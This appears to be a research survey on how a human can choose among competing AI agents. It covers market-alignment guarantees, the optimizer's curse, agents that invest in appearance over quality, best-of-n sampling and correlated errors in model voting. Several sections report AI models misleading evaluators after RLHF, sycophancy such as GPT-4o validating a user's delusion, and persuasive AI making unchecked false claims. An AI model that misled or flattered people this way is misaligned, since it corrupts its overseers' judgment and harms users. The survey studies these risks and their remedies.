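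The bidding ends only when both advisers are completely honest. Suppose that in some equilibrium the doctor gets *v* and prescribes drug A with probability *q*. Adviser A then gets *v* + 0.6(2*q* − 1), and adviser B gets *v* − 0.6(2*q* − 1). If either switched to complete honesty, the doctor would use that adviser and prescribe each drug half the time, so the adviser's bias would average out and the adviser would get 1. Neither gains by switching in equilibrium, so each must already get at least 1. Their payoffs add up to 2*v*, so *v* must be at least 1. The doctor therefore gets the first-best payoff of 1 in every equilibrium, although either adviser alone would be worthless to her.

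### Market alignment and the general guarantee

The same argument works for any number of agents, actions and states. In the model of Collina and colleagues, the designers commit to conversation rules, and the principal sees these rules before deciding how to question the agents. Chance then determines the state of the world, which nobody observes directly. The principal observes some evidence about the state, and the agents all observe the same set of other evidence. After a limited number of rounds of conversation, she chooses an action.

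Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for her utility from action *a* in state *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) for agent *i*'s. The agents satisfy market alignment with error ε if there are non-negative weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In geometric terms, her utility function lies within ε of the convex hull of theirs, apart from a constant. In the drug example, weights of one half each give an error of zero.

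The weights need not be equal. If adviser B's bias were 0.9 instead of 0.6, weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would cancel the biases exactly, while a simple average would leave a bias of 0.15 towards drug B. The weights appear only in the proof, and the doctor doesn't have to know them because she never combines the agents' answers herself.

The guarantee compares the human's payoff with *V*\*, the most she could get from a single agent that had her utility function and faced the same limits on conversation. If agents can communicate everything they know, *V*\* is the first-best. Let *C*\* be the conversation rule that this aligned agent would use. For the case where she evaluates all the agents and then picks one, the proof has four steps.

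1. Suppose that her payoff *V* in some equilibrium is below *V*\*. If any one agent switched to *C*\*, it would become the best agent for her and she would pick it. The result would be the same whichever agent switched.
2. In equilibrium, no agent gains by switching. Each agent's expected utility under *C*\* is therefore no higher than its expected utility in the equilibrium, or E\*[*U*ᵢ] ≤ E[*U*ᵢ].
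3. Multiply each agent's inequality by its weight and add them up. This gives E\*[Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ] ≤ E[Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ].
4. By market alignment, the left side is at least *V*\* − *c* − ε, and the right side is at most *V* − *c* + ε. The constant cancels, leaving *V* ≥ *V*\* − 2ε.

The human therefore loses at most 2ε in every equilibrium. One ε comes from overstating how much the agents would like the aligned policy, and the other from understating how much they like the equilibrium.

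With exact market alignment, no outcome can be better than the aligned policy for every agent that has a positive weight. If there were one, the weighted sum of the agents' utilities would be higher under it, and so would the principal's, but she cannot do better than *V*\*. Whatever the agents gain at her expense, at least one of them loses too, and that agent has a reason to offer her something better. (A later section covers agents that coordinate.)

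### Consulting every agent instead of choosing one

If the principal talks to all the agents before each decision, the first step of the proof can fail. Suppose the right action depends on two facts and each agent can send only one yes-or-no message. If one agent switches to the aligned policy, the principal learns one fact from that agent, plus whatever the other agent's old policy reveals. She learns the same fact whichever agent switches, but the remaining agent's old policy may reveal something different in each case, so she may act differently. The agents' inequalities then refer to different outcomes, and adding them up no longer proves the result.

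Collina and colleagues therefore need an extra condition, that the results are the same whichever agent switches to the aligned policy. It holds if the aligned policy would teach the human which action is best given everything that she and the agents know, because she would then take that action no matter who told her. One simple way to satisfy the condition is to allow messages long enough to contain all of an agent's evidence. Under this condition, her loss is again at most 2ε. The condition is unnecessary when she picks one agent, because she ignores what the others say.

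In either version, the agents have to respond to each other. The trial example can be extended with a prosecutor who always prefers a conviction, with the two lawyers' utilities adding up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer chose the scheme that would be best with no other lawyer present, the prosecutor would say nothing, because a judge without information convicts anyway. The defence lawyer would mislead the judge about half the guilty defendants, and the judge would still be right only two thirds of the time. A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would reveal the defendant's guilt. Consulting several agents with different biases is therefore not enough if each was built as though it had no rivals.

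### A softened best response

The extra condition is hard to meet when the principal can learn only approximately what each action is worth from a conversation. If two actions look almost equally good to her, a tiny difference between what she learns from agent 1 and what she learns from agent 2 could change which action she takes, and the agents might care a lot about that choice.

Collina and colleagues avoid this by having her use quantal response, a softened best response that behavioural economists use to model imperfect decisions. She takes each action with probability proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is her estimate of its value and λ measures how sharply she responds to differences in those estimates. With λ = 20, she chooses an action she values at 0.6 over one she values at 0.5 about 88 per cent of the time. With *m* actions, the average estimated value of her choice is at most ln(*m*)/λ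 below that of the action that looks best, or about 0.035 for two actions when λ = 20. She also reports her current estimates honestly in every round. This behaviour can reflect either limited rationality or a strategy she commits to.

Small differences in her estimates now cause only small changes in her behaviour. Suppose one agent switches to a reference policy, and the results differ by at most δ depending on which agent switches. Her payoff is then at least what that policy alone would give her, minus 2ε and δ. If she can learn the value of every action to within *s* from the policy, δ is at most e^(4λ*s*) − 1. With λ = 20, this limit is 0.08 for an error of 0.001 but 1.2 for an error of 0.01, which makes the guarantee worthless when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A smaller λ lowers the limit but makes her choices less accurate.

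To show that conversation can produce estimates this accurate, Collina and colleagues assume that her information and the agents' are substitutes. Roughly, learning one is less useful to someone who already has the other, as when both are noisy measurements of the same quantity. If she and an honest agent take turns reporting their estimates, they eventually agree, and under this assumption their shared estimate is close to the correct one. The resulting bound is very weak for conversations of realistic length. In a choice between two actions where the first-best is 1, guessing gives 0.5 and market alignment is exact, the bound guarantees her more than guessing only after more than 10¹⁹ rounds, whatever λ she uses. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds, since the bound covers the worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. The version in which she picks one agent avoids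 this problem.

### Is a human's utility close to a mixture of the agents'?

Collina and colleagues give two reasons why market alignment might hold. Commercial biases may cancel, as they do for the drug companies, provided every company with a stake has an agent in the market. Alternatively, developers may all try to match the user's true utility but make random errors. If these errors are independent and average to zero, a simple average of enough agents' utilities will be close to the user's.

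By their formula, the second route needs many agents. With ten actions and ten states, 415 agents are enough for a 95 per cent chance that ε is at most 0.1, which would limit the loss to 0.2. By comparison, the introduction to their paper names six AI providers. Better weights could reduce the number of agents needed, so they tested how well weighted combinations match a given set of preferences.

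For the ETHICS dataset, GPT-4.1 mini played the human by scoring 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt to judge like an everyday person with common sense. The same model then scored them again under each of the 100 reworded prompts described in the first section, and these sets of scores served as the agents' utilities. For MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the target was the average human rating of each film, and 100 rewordings of a prompt about ordinary tastes produced the agents. The researchers fitted the weights on part of each dataset and measured the error on the rest.

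When all 100 agents were available, the best combination with non-negative weights had an average squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single agent's on ETHICS and 75 per cent lower on MovieLens. This makes a typical error about 31 per cent smaller on ETHICS and 50 per cent smaller on MovieLens. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 made little difference. The best combinations used about 18 agents on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. The results were similar when the agents were based on six quite different characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios, or fans of different kinds of film.

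Simple averaging performed poorly on both datasets, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single agent. This counts against the idea that developers' errors are independent and cancel out, because the average of 100 agents would then have been close to the target. The reworded prompts probably shared a bias because one model produced all the scores, and models from different companies may also share biases if they learn from similar data. Even when agents share a bias, weighting them can make use of their remaining differences.

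One test used OpinionQA, which contains individual people's answers to Pew Research Center survey questions and the answer distributions of nine different language models, collected by 2023. On four groups of questions, with 50 people sampled for each, the best non-negative combination of models consistently matched a person's answers better than the best single model did. The error generally fell as the number of models increased.

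All three tests measure average error, while the theorem's ε is the largest error over every action and state. A combination can be close on average and still be badly wrong about one action the agents want the human to take. Collina and colleagues point out that the proof needs a match only on outcomes that can occur in equilibrium or under the aligned policy, but average error over a dataset doesn't measure that either.

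They also computed equilibria of small games in which the human picks one of five or six agents. The games used three tables of utilities, one built from MovieLens. The human had no information of her own, and the chosen agent sent her a single message. Each agent started with the policy that would be best for it if it were the only agent. The agents she had not picked then took turns offering policies that were better both for themselves and for her, until none could find such a policy. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium worst for her.

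The human's payoff was never below *V*\* − 2ε. It was usually higher, but it sometimes equalled this bound, so the bound cannot be improved in general. Adding agents tended to raise her payoff, and the second agent often raised it by a large amount. In about a quarter of the groups of agents drawn from the MovieLens table, the bidding process ended in an equilibrium that was better for her than the worst equilibrium.

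These experiments test whether the alignment condition can hold and what happens in small games that a computer can solve. None of them involved deployed agents or their developers choosing strategically what to tell a user, so it remains untested whether real competition pushes agents towards honesty in the way the proof requires.

### What the guarantee depends on

Market alignment fails if all the agents share a bias. Suppose that both advisers in the drug example favour drug A by 0.6, perhaps because both companies own shares in its maker. Every weighted average of their utilities then has the same bias. Both recommend drug A for every patient and get 1.1. Either would get only 1 by being honest, so this is an equilibrium, and the doctor gets 0.5, the same as with one adviser. The alignment error is 0.6, so the theorem guarantees her only 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is too low to be useful.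 Adding a hundred advisers with the same bias would not help. AI agents might share a preference for keeping users engaged or for avoiding legal liability, and competition would do little to reduce either.

The agents must also keep to the rules they commit to. Once the doctor has signed a contract with adviser A, the adviser would gain 0.1 per patient, on average, by going back to recommending drug A every time. If its company can update the adviser without her noticing, she gets 0.5 again. Collina and colleagues defend the assumption that agents keep their commitments on the grounds that training a new model is expensive. They accept that the assumption becomes less suitable as agents retain more memory and change over time, and that models of cheap talk might then fit better.

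The principal has to understand the agents' messages. If she consults every agent, she must know every conversation rule and correctly combine what she hears with her own information. Picking one agent is easier because she can compare agents by the results she gets from them, but she still has to interpret the chosen agent's advice correctly. The next section covers errors in such evaluations.

The theorem also assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium, which may be hard. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) study the version in which the receiver hears every sender. They prove that finding a sender's best reply is NP-hard even with two senders, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case as the numbers of states and actions grow. Finding a close approximation is just as hard. If the receiver has several equally good actions in some state, finding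 an equilibrium can be as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game, for which no efficient method is known either. But when she has a single best action in every state and the senders have enough different messages, full revelation is an equilibrium that is easy to find.

However, the senders may prefer other outcomes to full revelation. Hossain and colleagues generated 1,250 random games, trained neural networks to predict the senders' payoffs, and used the networks to search for local equilibria, in which no sender gains by changing its policy slightly. The policies they found typically gave the senders higher payoffs than full revelation would. Full revelation is best for the receiver, so she cannot gain from these alternatives and will usually lose. Exact market alignment would have ruled out any outcome that all the senders preferred to full revelation, but randomly generated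 utilities need not satisfy that condition.

These hardness results are a less serious problem for the guarantee of Collina and colleagues than they first appear, because the proof considers only one change of strategy, a switch to the policy that an aligned agent would use. The agents don't need to find their best replies, as long as each would notice if this switch would benefit it. If no agent could gain more than η by switching, the same steps show that the principal loses at most 2ε + η. But an agent that only makes small adjustments might never consider the switch, and the guarantee would not cover the policies it settled on. The hardness proofs also do not directly apply when the principal picks one agent, because she then hears only that agent's messages.

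### Agents with different information and many users

In the original model, there is one human user and every agent has the same evidence. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. It models multiple users who each pick one agent, and the agents may know different things.

When agents know different things, the guarantee covers only the information that all the agents needed for market alignment have in common. The proof requires that each of these agents can switch to the same policy, and an agent cannot base its advice on evidence it lacks. In the energy example from the first section, only agent A knew about the insulation plan, so the guarantee wouldn't ensure that the manager heard about it. Other agents can join the market without weakening the guarantee, even if their aims are completely different.

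With many users, the outcome can depend on whether an agent can treat them differently. Suppose two users each want to pick the right option out of 20. A right answer is worth 1 to a user, a wrong one 0, and abstaining 0.1. Without information, both users abstain, because a guess is worth only 0.05 on average. Two agents know the answer. Agent 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 is right and 2/3 if user 2 abstains. Agent 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped.

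If each agent must use one public policy for everyone, informing one user informs both. Agent 1 then gets at most 1/3 by revealing the answer, compared with 2/3 by saying nothing. Silence from both agents is an equilibrium in which each user gets 0.1. If the agents can personalise their policies, agent 1 gains by informing user 1 alone, and agent 2 gains by informing user 2 alone. Both users then get 1, while each agent gets 1/3, which is less than when both kept silent.

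Both versions of the example satisfy what the paper calls weak market alignment. This condition requires each agent's utility to be approximately a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and each user's utility to be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. If the agents are personalised, the condition guarantees every user nearly what an aligned agent with the shared information would give her. Agents that use one policy for everyone need a stronger condition, that each agent's own utility is close to a weighted combination of the users' utilities. The users then do well if one policy, such as revealing everything, is best for all of them. In tests on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as agents, the errors were about 40 per cent larger for the stronger condition than for the weak one.

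A human who relies on a public model can also become worse off when somebody else starts using it. In another of the paper's examples, a single agent tells its only user the truth, and her payoff is 1. When a second user arrives, the agent has a strong interest in keeping him uninformed, so it stops giving information to either of them. The first user's payoff falls to two thirds, although neither her preferences nor the agent's preferences about her have changed. With personalised agents, she would keep the guarantee she had before he arrived.

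## What happens when the human misjudges the proposals?

A principal can take the best offer, or rely on the agent that serves her best, only if she can tell which one that is. In earlier sections, she sometimes stopped a good action by mistake or chose somewhat randomly between close alternatives, but the agents did not cause these errors. In the models below, she sees the value of each proposal with some error, and the agents may be able to influence it.

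### The best-looking proposal is usually overrated

Suppose ten agents each submit a proposal and none tries to mislead the human. The proposals' true values and her evaluation errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors average zero. A proposal's apparent value is its true value plus her error, so apparent values have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the proposal that looks best appears about 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.2 better than the average proposal. Only half the variance in apparent value comes from real differences, so its true value is about 1.1 above average. If she could see the true values, she could choose a proposal worth about 1.54 more than average.

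*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Even if the human's estimate of each proposal is unbiased, the one she chooses tends to disappoint, because a proposal is more likely to come top if she has overrated it. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The option that looks best then appears to be worth 0.85 on average. The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one can come top without being overrated. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for the case where neighbouring true values are one standard deviation of error apart.

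The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to move each estimate towards what the principal expected before she read the proposal. Let *m* be the average true value of proposals of this kind, τ² the variance of their true values, and σ² the variance of her error. If everything is normally distributed, her best estimate for a proposal that looks worth *s* is

*m* + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (*s* − *m*).

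In the example the fraction is one half, so the estimate of 2.2 becomes 1.1. She still chooses the same proposal, because shrinking every estimate by the same fraction doesn't change their order. But if her existing plan is worth 1.5 more than the average proposal, she should now keep that plan.

Correcting for the human's errors can change the order of the proposals when she judges some less accurately than others. Suppose one proposal looks worth 2 and her error has a standard deviation of 0.5, while another looks worth 2.5 and her error has a standard deviation of 1.5. The corrected values are 1.6 and 0.8, so she should choose the first proposal even though it looks worse.

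To make this correction, she needs to know *m*, τ and σ, usually from a record of past proposals and their outcomes. Companies that run many experiments have such records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the prior from data on experiments at Meta, and varies the amount of shrinkage between experiments so that a wrong prior does less damage. A principal with AI agents may have only a short record, and it goes out of date when a developer updates an agent or the agent learns what she tends to approve.

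### When agents can work on appearance

Suppose each agent can divide one unit of effort between improving its proposal and making it look better. Each unit spent on quality adds 1 to the proposal's true value but *d* to its apparent value, because the principal notices only part of the improvement. Each unit spent on appearance adds *p* to the apparent value and nothing to the true value.

If an agent cares only about winning, it puts all its effort into appearance whenever *p* is greater than *d*. A higher apparent value raises its chance of winning whatever the others do, so this is the only Nash equilibrium, however many agents there are. All the proposals then have a true value of 0. Even if the principal fully understands this and discounts every proposal accordingly, their order stays the same, so each agent still has the same reason to work on appearance.

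An agent that also cares about quality faces a trade-off. Let its payoff be 1 + *c* × (true value) if she chooses its proposal, and 0 otherwise. Suppose all *n* agents are working only on appearance, and one of them considers moving a small amount of effort to quality. Per unit of effort moved, its payoff from winning rises by a fraction *c*. Its chance of winning falls by a fraction (*p* − *d*)*M*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of her normally distributed errors and *M* is the average highest value among *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The agents therefore all stay with appearance if

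(*p* − *d*)*M*/σ > *c*.

*M* is 0.56 for two agents, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. With *d* = 0.5, *p* = 0.8, *c* = 0.3 and σ = 1, the left side is 0.17 for two agents, and the agents put all their effort into quality. With four or more agents, the left side exceeds 0.3, and they put all their effort into appearance. Going from two agents to ten lowers the principal's payoff from 1 to 0. When she could verify the proposals, adding an agent never hurt her in this way.

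Making her judgements more consistent can also backfire. If σ falls to 0.5 with two agents, the left side rises to 0.34 and both agents switch to appearance, because she now rewards presentation more reliably and so gives them a stronger incentive to work on it. To prevent this, she would need to notice more of the real quality (raising *d*) or be less impressed by presentation (lowering *p*).

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, gave the general version of this argument for employees who divide their time between tasks. A bonus for the tasks an employer can measure draws effort away from those she can't. A fixed wage may then be better, provided the employee does some useful work without a bonus. In the model above, winning corresponds to the bonus, and *c* measures how much an agent cares about quality apart from winning.

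### Why contests favour gambles

An agent can also improve its chances of being chosen by making its proposal's apparent value less predictable. Suppose there are five agents, and a safe proposal always looks worth 5 to the principal. If all five play safe, each wins one time in five. If one agent instead submits a proposal that looks worth 10 with probability 0.4 and worthless otherwise, it wins 40 per cent of the time, even though its proposal looks worth only 4 on average. Gambling in this way improves an agent's chances however many of the others do it, so in equilibrium all five gamble.

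If the gambles really vary in value, the principal benefits. At least one of the five succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent, so she gets 9.2 on average instead of 5. If every gamble is really worth 4 and only her impression of it varies, she gets 4 instead of 5 and usually believes she has chosen something worth 10.

With *n* agents, the first agent to gamble benefits if its chance of looking outstanding is greater than 1/*n*, so with twenty agents a 6 per cent chance is enough.

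Gambling also makes it harder to pick out the better agents. *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) models a contest in which strong agents beat weak ones if everyone plays safe, but a successful gamble by either type beats every safe proposal. Suppose half of all agents are strong, and a gamble succeeds with probability 0.30 for a strong agent and 0.24 for a weak one. With two agents, a weak one that plays safe wins a quarter of the time, because its rival is also weak half the time and they then tie. That is slightly better than gambling, so both types play safe and a strong agent wins 75 per cent of the time. With three agents, a weak one that plays safe would win only one time in twelve, so it gambles. Strong agents still play safe, and a strong agent now wins only 63 per cent of the time, even though a group of three is more likely to include one.

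The model limits each agent to two options. Hvide and Kristiansen report that if agents could increase the variance of normally distributed results without limit or penalty, weak agents would do so until the outcome was completely random. A strong agent would then be no more likely to win than a weak one.

### Choosing among many answers from one model

AI developers use a similar selection process in best-of-*n* sampling. A language model generates *n* answers to the same question, and a reward model trained to score answers picks the highest-scoring one. The answers don't come from competing agents, so this case shows the effects of imperfect selection when nobody is trying to exploit it.

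Adding proposals does not always do harm. In the example with normal values and errors, the best-looking of a hundred proposals looks 3.5 above average and is worth 1.8, compared with 1.1 for the best-looking of ten. But more proposals can do harm if the scores of bad ones are more spread out than the scores of good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses questions with definite right answers. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with the number of answers sampled and then falls towards zero.

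Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. In a comparison of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one scores higher 71 per cent of the time. In a large sample, however, the highest scores come mostly from the group with the wider spread. Yano and colleagues estimate the number of candidates at which wrong answers catch up as

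exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)],

which is about 7 in this example. They describe it as a rough scale, and it is indeed rough. A direct calculation shows that the best wrong answer matches the best correct one, on average, when there are about 27 of each. The number is also very sensitive to the spreads. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.25 instead of 1.5, the formula would give about 3,000.

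Yano and colleagues found patterns consistent with their theory in synthetic data and in real reward-model scores. When agents compete, their own choices could produce the wide spread among bad proposals, because weak agents gain by gambling on the human's errors.

A second problem arises when acceptable proposals are rare. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) analyses hard questions on which best-of-*n* tends to accept an unacceptable answer. Suppose 1 proposal in 100 is acceptable, and the principal mistakenly passes 1 in 20 of the unacceptable ones. With ten proposals, the chance that at least one is acceptable is about 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one unacceptable proposal passes is about 40 per cent. The principal would then usually be wrong to adopt the best proposal that passes.

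### Do models trained on approval become more convincing than correct?

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people approve of or that a reward model predicts they will approve of. If evaluators notice style more easily than accuracy, the effort model predicts that training will improve style.

The best-known experiment on this question is now in dispute. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. They approved more answers after the models were trained, but hardly any more answers were correct. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent.

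Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the original study's code. In the story task, the reward model never saw the story, and the model being trained saw so little of it that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. In one of the two versions of the task, they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, so they have not shown that the original effect disappears in every setting.

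The effort model fits both results. A reward model without access to the story cannot reward accuracy, so *d* is close to zero and it rewards only convincing arguments. With access to the story, it rewards accuracy too. The original experiment is therefore more informative about training with an evaluator who lacks the evidence than about RLHF in general.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' approval has misled people in practice. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the model validated a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. But according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Shapira and Benade show that training on human preferences can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the bias in the comparisons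 people make.

Style and accuracy can also conflict directly. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained models to sound warmer and then tested them on questions where the user had stated a false belief. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. Users may not penalise such a model. In an experiment reviewed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

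### How well people detect false claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did. AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, an AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

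The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivered. Its messages averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

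Participants could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. In the effort model, checking a claim before making it would add almost nothing to its apparent value.

These participants differ from a principal choosing a plan. They heard one persuader at a time, mostly on matters of opinion, and nothing suggests that they lost anything by being wrong. A principal who compares rival plans and bears the consequences may check more carefully. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. That decline would not help a principal who approves a plan at the end of the conversation and cannot reverse it.

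### What the remedies cost

The principal can weaken the agents' incentive to work on appearance by choosing at random among several proposals that look good enough. In the effort model, *M* is then the average score of the proposals in the draw, measured in standard deviations of her error. The table applies this rule to both ten-proposal examples. In the first, the proposals differ in value and the agents don't respond to the rule. In the second, identical agents decide where to put their effort.

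| Choice rule | Average value when proposals differ and agents don't respond | Where identical agents put their effort |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best-looking proposal | 1.09 | Appearance |
| Draw from the best-looking three | 0.75 | Appearance |
| Draw from the best-looking five | 0.52 | Quality |
| Draw from all ten | 0 | Quality |

Under the rule that discourages agents from working on appearance, she also uses less of what she has learned about the proposals. Drawing from five is worthwhile only if the agents' work improves enough to outweigh the loss from weaker selection. She also has to commit to the draw, because once she has read the proposals she will often prefer the one that looks best.

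A lottery also discourages gambling. Suppose the principal draws at random from all proposals that look worth at least 5. Against four rivals who play safe, an agent wins 20 per cent of the time if it also plays safe, but only 8 per cent if it gambles. When all five play safe, the principal gets 5, which is better than 4 if the variation was only in her impression, but worse than 9.2 if it was real.

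In the model in *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (Fang and Noe, 2018), contestants can choose any distribution of performance with a given average, and weak ones take risks to compete with strong ones. Fang and Noe find that if there are enough contestants for each place, the organiser can approve more of them than there are places and draw lots without lowering the average quality of the winners, because risk-taking has already made the very top scores less informative about ability.

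Inviting fewer agents also gives them less incentive to gamble or to work on how their proposals look, but it leaves her less to choose from. In the example where agents don't respond to the rule, going from ten proposals to two lowers the value of the best-looking one from 1.09 to 0.40. Yano and colleagues suggest a related rule for best-of-*n* sampling, which is to stop when the scores indicate that more candidates would do harm. Without knowing which answers are correct, the rule sorts the scores into two groups and treats the group with the higher average as correct. It would fail if agents made bad proposals look better on average than good ones.

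The principal can also mark down proposals that she finds hard to judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) derives bounds that favour such pessimistic selection over best-of-*n* in a simple mathematical model. However, she will then reject some excellent but unfamiliar proposals. She also needs to know which proposals she is judging badly, and the participants in the persuasion experiments mostly did not know this.

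She could limit the length of each proposal. In the persuasion experiments, the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers restricted both the length and the speed of its messages, so limiting length alone might achieve less. A limit would also cut true claims along with false ones, and would not by itself help her tell them apart. Testing a plan on a small scale, or checking a random sample of its claims, does more to help her judge its quality. These checks take time for each proposal she examines, unless she can get other agents to look for faults, as a later section discusses.

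## What if the human follows a majority of the agents, or lets any one of them veto?

A principal who judges proposals badly can ask the agents to judge them for her. One agent proposes an action, and several agents recommend approving or rejecting it. She might approve the action if a majority supports it, or only if no agent objects.

### Why a majority can be right more often than its members

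Suppose three agents each give the right recommendation 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. With eleven agents it is right about 92 per cent of the time.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. If voters choose between two options, and each is right independently with the same probability *p* above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority's chance falls towards zero instead. Three agents that are each right 40 per cent of the time give a correct majority only 35 per cent of the time.

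The benefit of following a majority depends on how independent the agents' errors are. If the agents always give the same answer, a majority of eleven is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as one agent. Keeping the agents from talking to each other doesn't make their errors independent. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* points out that voters who never influence one another still share evidence, concepts and methods, which tend to make them right or wrong together.

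Suppose that in four cases out of five the evidence is clear and each agent is right 80 per cent of the time. In the fifth case the evidence misleads them all, and each is right only 30 per cent of the time. Each agent is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is now right 76 per cent of the time with three agents and 81 per cent with eleven. With a very large number of agents the figure approaches 80 per cent, because the majority is almost always wrong when the evidence misleads. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that circumstances push the individual voters' chance of being right below one half.

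### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An agent voting on a rival's proposal may miss a fault for the same reason.

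More recent figures are no better. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a human could not tell which one by counting votes.

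Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors reduce a panel's accuracy. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, their majority would have been correct about 94 per cent of the time. The actual majority was correct 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

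Kohli summarises the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, the votes of *n* agents vary as much as those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2. More models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but Kohli found nearly the same effective number, 2.0, on a set of comparisons with definite answers. The comparison with the best single model is weaker evidence against panels than it seems, since a principal may not know which model is best. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) instead compared panels with the average single judge and found that panels were less biased. Most of the gain came from adding the second judge, and judges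 after the third added little.

The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, which is not the same as accuracy. If agents were right 60 per cent of the time on hard questions and 80 per cent on easy ones, their errors would be correlated, yet a large enough majority would almost always be right. To get a limit on accuracy, one has to assume something about how often the agents fail together. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) assumes that an agent errs when the sum of a shared and an individual random influence, both normally distributed, crosses a cutoff. For agents that are each right with probability α, the majority's error rate then approaches

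Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√*r*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *r* is the correlation between the agents' underlying sums. With *r* and α set to match Kohli's panel, the limit on accuracy comes out at about 72 per cent, so nine models had already reached it. The formula is for two possible answers and Kohli's task had three, so the match is partly luck.

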